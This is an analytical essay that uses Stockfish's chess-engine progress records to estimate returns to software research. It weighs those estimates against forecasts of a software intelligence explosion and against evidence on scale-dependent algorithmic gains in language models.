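Stockfish's developers report progress in Elo, but the equation measures it in compute. Erdil and colleagues followed the advice of a major Stockfish contributor and converted a gain of ΔE Elo into a compute saving by a factor of exp(ΔE/143), so every 99 Elo counts as a doubling. This rate matches the gain from small speed-ups in the long test, 1.43 Elo per 1%. *Useful data* recommends that rule only for speed-ups below about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues applied it across several doublings.

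Their value of r depends directly on how many Elo points they assume a doubling is worth. The Elo record determines how fast progress slows per point gained. If a doubling is worth fewer points, the same record contains more doublings, so progress slows less with each one and β falls in proportion. λ stays the same, so r is 0.83 × 99 divided by the assumed gain per doubling. The table gives r for several assumed gains.

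| Elo per doubling | Basis for the rate | r | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | Small speed-ups in Stockfish's short test | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 126 | hippke's matches between Stockfish 3 and 13 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 99 | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 70 | The old rule of thumb | 1.17 | 0.21 |
| 41 | Stockfish 14 and 17 in long games | 1.99 | 0.36 |

The threshold is about 82 Elo per doubling, in the middle of the plausible range. The gain per doubling also varies between engines. Osterlund reported in *Elo versus speed* that his engine Texel gained much more than the usual 50 to 70 Elo when he made it about twice as fast.

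Assuming a constant rate between Elo and computing power is a worse problem than using the wrong rate, because each doubling of computing power added fewer Elo as Stockfish got stronger. A point gained in 2023 therefore saved more computing power than a point gained in 2014, and converting both at the same rate makes recent progress look too slow. Direct matches against older versions show no such slowdown. Stockfish's efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years between versions 3 and 13 and about every 1.2 years between versions 14 and 17, although its Elo gains per year had roughly halved. The two figures come from separate sets of matches played at different speeds, and the second comes from the Stockfish project itself, but they suggest that β is too high and r too low.

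The Elo series also has a break. According to a comment on Lichess, the project's progress tests stopped using balanced openings in June 2023 because so few games had a winner.

Erdil and colleagues recognise that no single number describes software efficiency if an improvement saves more compute in large applications than in small ones. For example, Stockfish 17 saved more compute relative to version 14 in long games than in short ones.

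### Cause and effect in the testing record

The link between tests and progress is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.004), but progress may also have caused some of the testing. NNUE gave developers many new ideas to try, and success may have attracted volunteers. This problem, which economists call endogeneity, could make the estimate of λ too high or too low.

The usual remedy is to find something that changed the number of tests without affecting progress in any other way. For example, if a large donor's machines had broken down for three months, researchers could see how much Stockfish's progress slowed. Erdil and colleagues looked for something like this but found nothing they trusted. They warn that additional controls or a different model could overturn the result.

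Counting tests also leaves out some of the research input. A test of a tiny gain takes many more games than a test of a large one, but each counts as one test. The count also omits the computing used to produce Leela's data. If total research input grew faster than 23% a year, each unit achieved less than the estimate implies, so r would be lower.

Test games give another reason to doubt that the r = 1 threshold applies. A better Stockfish doesn't reduce the computing power needed for each test game, since a ten-second game lasts ten seconds whichever version plays it, and the next version's improvements may be harder to detect. Epoch AI's research summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, says that the simple model overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments need computation that better software can't reduce.

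They also point out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster hardware lets people explore more complex algorithms. If so, software might have progressed more slowly without that hardware. Chess offers direct evidence of this in the volume of testing and the data used to train NNUE, but it doesn't show how much slower progress would have been.

For testing alone, the fitted equation roughly implies that if the number of tests per day stopped growing, each doubling of Stockfish's efficiency would take about 39% longer than the one before. At 41 Elo per doubling instead of 99, each would take about 15% longer. In either case, progress would slow but not stop, as long as the developers could still detect the remaining improvements with the same number of games.

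## How far the record carries over to AI systems

Stockfish only plays chess, so a stronger version doesn't help its developers write the next one, whereas an AI system that can do AI research could help build its own successor. Some researchers expect this to cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI software improves ever faster on a fixed stock of hardware. They usually assume that software which reduces the compute needed for training also makes the best AI systems more capable. Chess and Go offer a partial test of that assumption.

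### From cheaper training to greater capability

Forethought, a research organisation, modelled how quickly AI software would improve once AI had replaced every human researcher at an AI company (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 2025). In the model, the company's computing power then stays fixed, while its research labour grows in proportion to the quality of its software. In the median case, progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, so software that had doubled in quality every three months doubles in about 11 days.

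What happens next depends on r, the returns to research effort, which was about 0.83 for Stockfish. In the model, each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the amount of labour doubles. With the median values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. With r = 0.83 it would take about 4% more. The model also lowers r as software approaches its limits, so any acceleration eventually ends. Forethought put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%, while warning that guesswork drives much of the result.

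Suppose a new training method reaches the old level of capability with a tenth of the compute. Forecasters multiply the actual training compute by ten to get "effective compute", and assume that the new method, given the full budget, produces a system as good as the old method would with ten times the budget. Epoch AI illustrates this as a sideways shift in the curve of capability against training compute. As in chess, the shift turns a saving in compute at fixed strength into higher peak performance.

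Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, shows that software can reduce the compute needed to match existing performance without raising peak performance. The language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the original. But as Epoch AI notes, a developer whose largest model took 10²⁵ operations to train can't use distillation to produce a better model with another 10²⁵ operations.

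Forethought's researchers avoided this mistake when they estimated how far software could improve. They measured how much more capability the same training compute could yield, not how little compute could yield the same capability. They assumed that the first AI able to replace human researchers would take 10²⁸ operations to train, roughly 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimated that software could improve by a factor of 10² to 10⁶ before it matched the brain's efficiency. Better data and better learning algorithms than the brain's might add a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

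That is the right definition for a question about peak performance. But the model's value of r is based on records of how quickly the compute needed for a given result has fallen, so the forecast still depends on those savings converting into higher peak performance.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made the conversion a separate quantity that someone could measure. In their basic model of AI research, progress keeps accelerating on fixed compute if

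a + b × c > 1.

Each letter is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements is a, the effect of AI capability on that rate is b, and the effect of efficiency on capability is c. If AI capability had a hard ceiling, c would fall towards zero as systems approached it, and better algorithms would stop making AI a better researcher. Cunningham and colleagues estimated from limited data that each one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents were launched, and that it is rising.

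A compute saving that doesn't raise peak performance could still speed up research, because a company could run more copies of the same AI researcher. Forethought estimated r at between 1 and 2 when it counted only savings of this kind. Chess has no equivalent, because even a thousand copies of Stockfish 3 can't do research on chess engines.

### The deduction for fixed hardware

Forethought's main estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought then made five adjustments.

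| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives access to more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought cut r from 3 to 1.7 to remove the gains from adapting software to larger computers, which Christiano wanted to separate out in chess. Hardware would stay at the same scale during a software intelligence explosion, so researchers couldn't find easy improvements by moving to larger computers. Forethought estimated the effect by comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed, which excludes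 methods that work only at larger scales, and found a doubling every 16 months. Forethought therefore multiplied r by 9/16.

OpenAI's measurement resembles Christiano's match at the old engine's level of play. OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold in seven years. If it had halved every 9 months, it would have fallen about 650-fold. Removing adaptation left half the doublings in Christiano's hypothetical chess example, and Forethought kept slightly more than half.

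The chess measurements suggest a deduction of similar size. At the 1995 level of play, better software halved the necessary compute about every 3.5 years. At a modern level, the halving time between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 was 1.6 years, or about 2.3 years without NNUE. The ratio of the modern halving time to the 1995-level one is therefore between 0.46 and 0.66, a range that includes 9/16. However, the measurements cover different periods, and Fishtest may have sped up research in the later one, so the match could be a coincidence.

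Both deductions may be too large. Few people still write chess engines for small machines, and researchers have had little reason to keep improving AlexNet-level image recognition, so measurements at an old level can understate progress. A company in a software intelligence explosion would have hardware fixed at the largest scale of its time, and its AI researchers would work at that scale full time. The two image-recognition studies also used different methods, which could explain some of the gap.

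Without the deduction, the table's final value of r would be about 2.1 instead of 1.2. Forethought did not apply this or the other two reductions to the estimate of 1 to 2 for running more copies. Applying all three would lower that range to roughly 0.3 to 0.6, which is too low for extra copies alone to make progress accelerate.

### The case against board games

Some commenters on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* doubted that chess offers much evidence about AI. One argued that for most of its history computer chess had improved through tricks specific to the game, such as faster ways to store a board, better evaluation functions, and tables of openings and endings. On some other computing problems, the commenter wrote, a single paper cut the necessary computation by 20 orders of magnitude, while on others nearly all the progress came from hardware.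 Future AI could fall anywhere in that range, and chess data don't show where.

The commenter also objected to how Christiano chose his example. Chess has a long, smooth record because progress was slow and steady. If one discovery had solved the game in 1975, nobody would have kept rating lists for the next fifty years. Someone who picks a field because its data are good will therefore tend to pick one without breakthroughs, and may conclude that breakthroughs are rare.

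The rules of board games also make the record harder to apply to AI. Perfect play limits how strong an engine can get, as in Jones's experiments with Hex, and draws hide part of the improvement in strong chess engines well before that limit. No one knows where the limit is for AI research, if there is one, and Forethought's range for the remaining improvement spans ten orders of magnitude. Chess and Go also have an exact measure of success. A Stockfish developer can play 160,000 games to find out whether a change helps, but AI developers rely on benchmarks, and a model trained to do well on a benchmark may not do as well at real work. Software research may therefore be easier to automate in chess than in most of AI.

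The most serious objection is that most of the chess evidence compares how well programs play with a given number of nodes or seconds per move, while forecasts of a software intelligence explosion mostly concern training compute. Another commenter, who knew Go engines well, said that most of what Christiano wanted to measure came down to training neural networks, which older engines didn't do. A forecaster therefore needs a separate argument to apply gains in search efficiency to training.

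Christiano agreed that people had started early on board games because there was an obvious, simple way to begin. But he described machine learning, too, as "a slow accumulation of little tricks". He also knew of very few cases in which a sudden breakthrough had transformed a problem people already cared about, since the breakthroughs had usually come before the problem mattered.

His main reply was that evidence from several fields adds up. If doubling the research effort doubled performance in chess, SAT solving, factoring large numbers and image recognition, that would be some reason to expect the same of neural networks. If such returns were rare, he would be more sceptical that they would last in AI, even if early measurements there looked good. He expected AI that helps with research to resemble these problems more than multiplication, where there is little left to discover.

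This reply answers the complaint that chess is only one field, as long as the argument doesn't rely on chess alone. The estimates of r, 0.83 for Stockfish and 1.4 for image recognition before any adjustments, suggest that the returns to software research are near the threshold of 1, but they don't establish whether r for AI research is above or below it. The reply is weaker against the objection about training compute, because SAT solvers and factoring programs don't train large networks either. KataGo's roughly fiftyfold saving in training compute is the best evidence from the games on that point, and language models provide direct evidence.

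### How language-model gains change with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured efficiency by the compute a model needs to reach a given loss, its error in predicting the next piece of text. They took a small transformer and removed its modern features one at a time. Most features had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the main type of language network before the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the changes partly substituted for one another, as Stockfish's search techniques do.

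Estimates from other studies for better data and for features they had not tested raised the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000. So they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes to see whether the saving changed with scale. If C is the training compute in operations, the results fit these curves:

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. It needs about a seventh of the compute to match the LSTM at a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, and each further tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the saving by about 1.9. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes this kind of progress as a multiplier on compute that grows with the budget.

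These curves allow a version of Christiano's two matches on paper. At 2017 budgets, according to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed about 1/77 of the LSTM's compute. At the modern level, by the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much compute to equal a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 budget. That is 11.8 doublings, compared with 6.3 at the old level. The LSTM never quite levels off, so it could always catch up with enough hardware, but the multiple it needs keeps growing.

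The other large change was in how developers used a bigger compute budget. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of the extra compute into larger networks and relatively little into more data. Two years later, the researchers who trained the Chinchilla model found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at moderate budgets, but the older one wastes more compute as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the new rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

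They put the total gain at that scale at a factor of 3,360. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the improvements that don't depend on scale account for a factor of 2.6. Measured in doublings, the two changes that do depend on scale, including the switch to transformers, supply 88% of the progress. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as low as a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that they credit to ten years of hardware improvement.

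The 3,360 figure is very uncertain. The largest networks in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated their results about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute they used. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the figure ranged from 485 to 35,860. They may also have underestimated the LSTM, since few people have worked out how to train large LSTMs well.

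In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested individual changes at two network sizes. They trained each network for 50,000 steps and compared the compute it needed to reach the same loss as a baseline. The comparison is expressed as a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means the change saved compute.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
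| Multi-query attention (uses less memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps the network's values in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word positions as rotations) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

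Sanderson and colleagues had classed the first two as compute-dependent, and their effect improved with network size, from harmful to roughly neutral. The other three were supposed to help equally at every scale, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the network roughly doubled in size. The study tested only two sizes in short training runs, so that fall could be a real trend or chance. The figures for the larger network also look inconsistent, because both compute-dependent methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition should have given them gains above 1.

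For larger changes, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results, which gave a saving of 20 to 50 times for the transformer but less than a factor of two each for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), one of them attributed perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent changes, which is probably too high. Multiplying the midpoints of the study's estimates gives a factor of about 1,600 for those changes and 2.8 for the rest. Measured in doublings, compute-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, the same share as in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

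Other evidence suggests that software has become much better at reaching a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of that reduction. Epoch AI argues that much of the measured progress may come from better training data, whose effect Gundlach and colleagues did not test. It also points out that AI capabilities improved during a recent year when training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if most gains come from applying old ideas at larger scales.

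### Who gains, and who can find the improvements

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the biggest budgets benefit most from methods that save more compute at larger scales. This makes software progress look like a way to raise peak performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) seems to contradict their conclusion. According to that study, scale is the main driver of performance at the frontier, while better techniques matter more for small, cheap models that match the large models of earlier years.

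Both findings can be true. The saving from a new method may be largest at the frontier and still explain only a small part of the difference between this year's best model and last year's, because the compute budget also grew. If a larger budget makes an existing method more effective, the second study also attributes to scale some of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues would attribute to software. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion hold the budget fixed, which rules out both the extra compute and the larger savings that come with it.

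Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that loss using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Training efficiency improved by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 as compute budgets grew, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it improved by a factor of 155, doubling about every 13 months. If the 2025 model had used that comparison in place of the 9/16 deduction, its median r would have been about 1.1 instead of 1.2. The later version's figures, 3,360 with growing budgets and 20 with fixed compute, would lower it to about 0.8, so the choice of scale can move the estimate across the threshold.

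Fixed compute could also make improvements harder to find. In 2026, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at a large scale, so researchers with large computers would almost certainly notice the idea. On a small computer, its advantage might be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary tuning. An improvement that harms small models but helps large ones is even harder to find, since researchers will normally reject it before they try it at scale. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which helped produce today's reasoning models, may be an example, because a weak model solves too few problems to learn from its successes.

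Tom Davidson of Forethought has disputed how much this matters. According to Josephson, he argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford frontier training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than researchers had a few years ago. Both points are consistent with a software intelligence explosion that starts on very large computers, because a company with today's hardware could keep running experiments of that size. It would run out of scale-dependent improvements only after it had explored what it could learn from experiments on that hardware, and no one knows how long that would take.

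Scale-dependence can also make an explosion seem more likely. If each new scale of computing opens up a new set of improvements, a company that stopped adding hardware at 10³² operations might find many that do not show up at 10²⁷. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how much remained to be found. Forethought's notes leave the overall effect uncertain. Epoch AI's essay leans slightly the other way, judging an explosion less likely than before but still possible.

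### Which findings have a counterpart

In both chess engines and AI systems, the gain from a software change can depend on scale. Some Stockfish settings weaken the engine in short games but strengthen it in very long ones, much as sparse attention hurts a small network but not a larger one. Gains can also fade with scale. One change to Stockfish passed the short test and failed the long one, and Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small AI experiments and fail in large ones. Stockfish's long test takes about six times as much computing as the short one, while a test at the full scale of a new AI model can take as much computing as training the model itself.

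KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo with less training compute, and language models have shown similar gains. Epoch AI compares gpt-oss-20b, a recent open model from OpenAI, with GPT-3 from 2020, which took the same amount of compute to train. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so better software raised the performance achievable with a fixed amount of training compute. But such a comparison can leave out the compute used to produce training data with other models, as with Stockfish's use of Leela's games.

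The reasoning that newer language models do before they answer is the closest counterpart to an engine's search. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. They also use more compute to answer, so this is partly an exchange of one kind of compute for another, as in Jones's experiments with Hex. Language models have no equivalent of the long series of chess results at fixed playing compute, because nobody has spent decades rating successive models at equal thinking time.

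Draws compress chess ratings, and the language-model evidence contains no equivalent effect. Loss does have a floor, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9 for their data, but no one knows what a model at that floor could do, so the floor can't serve as a reference point the way perfect play does in Hex.

Nobody has trained an LSTM with the budget of a current frontier model, just as nobody has given a 1995 chess engine enough time to draw level with Stockfish. The estimate that an LSTM would need 3,600 times the compute comes from extrapolating a curve fitted to networks small enough to train in a few days on eight graphics processors.
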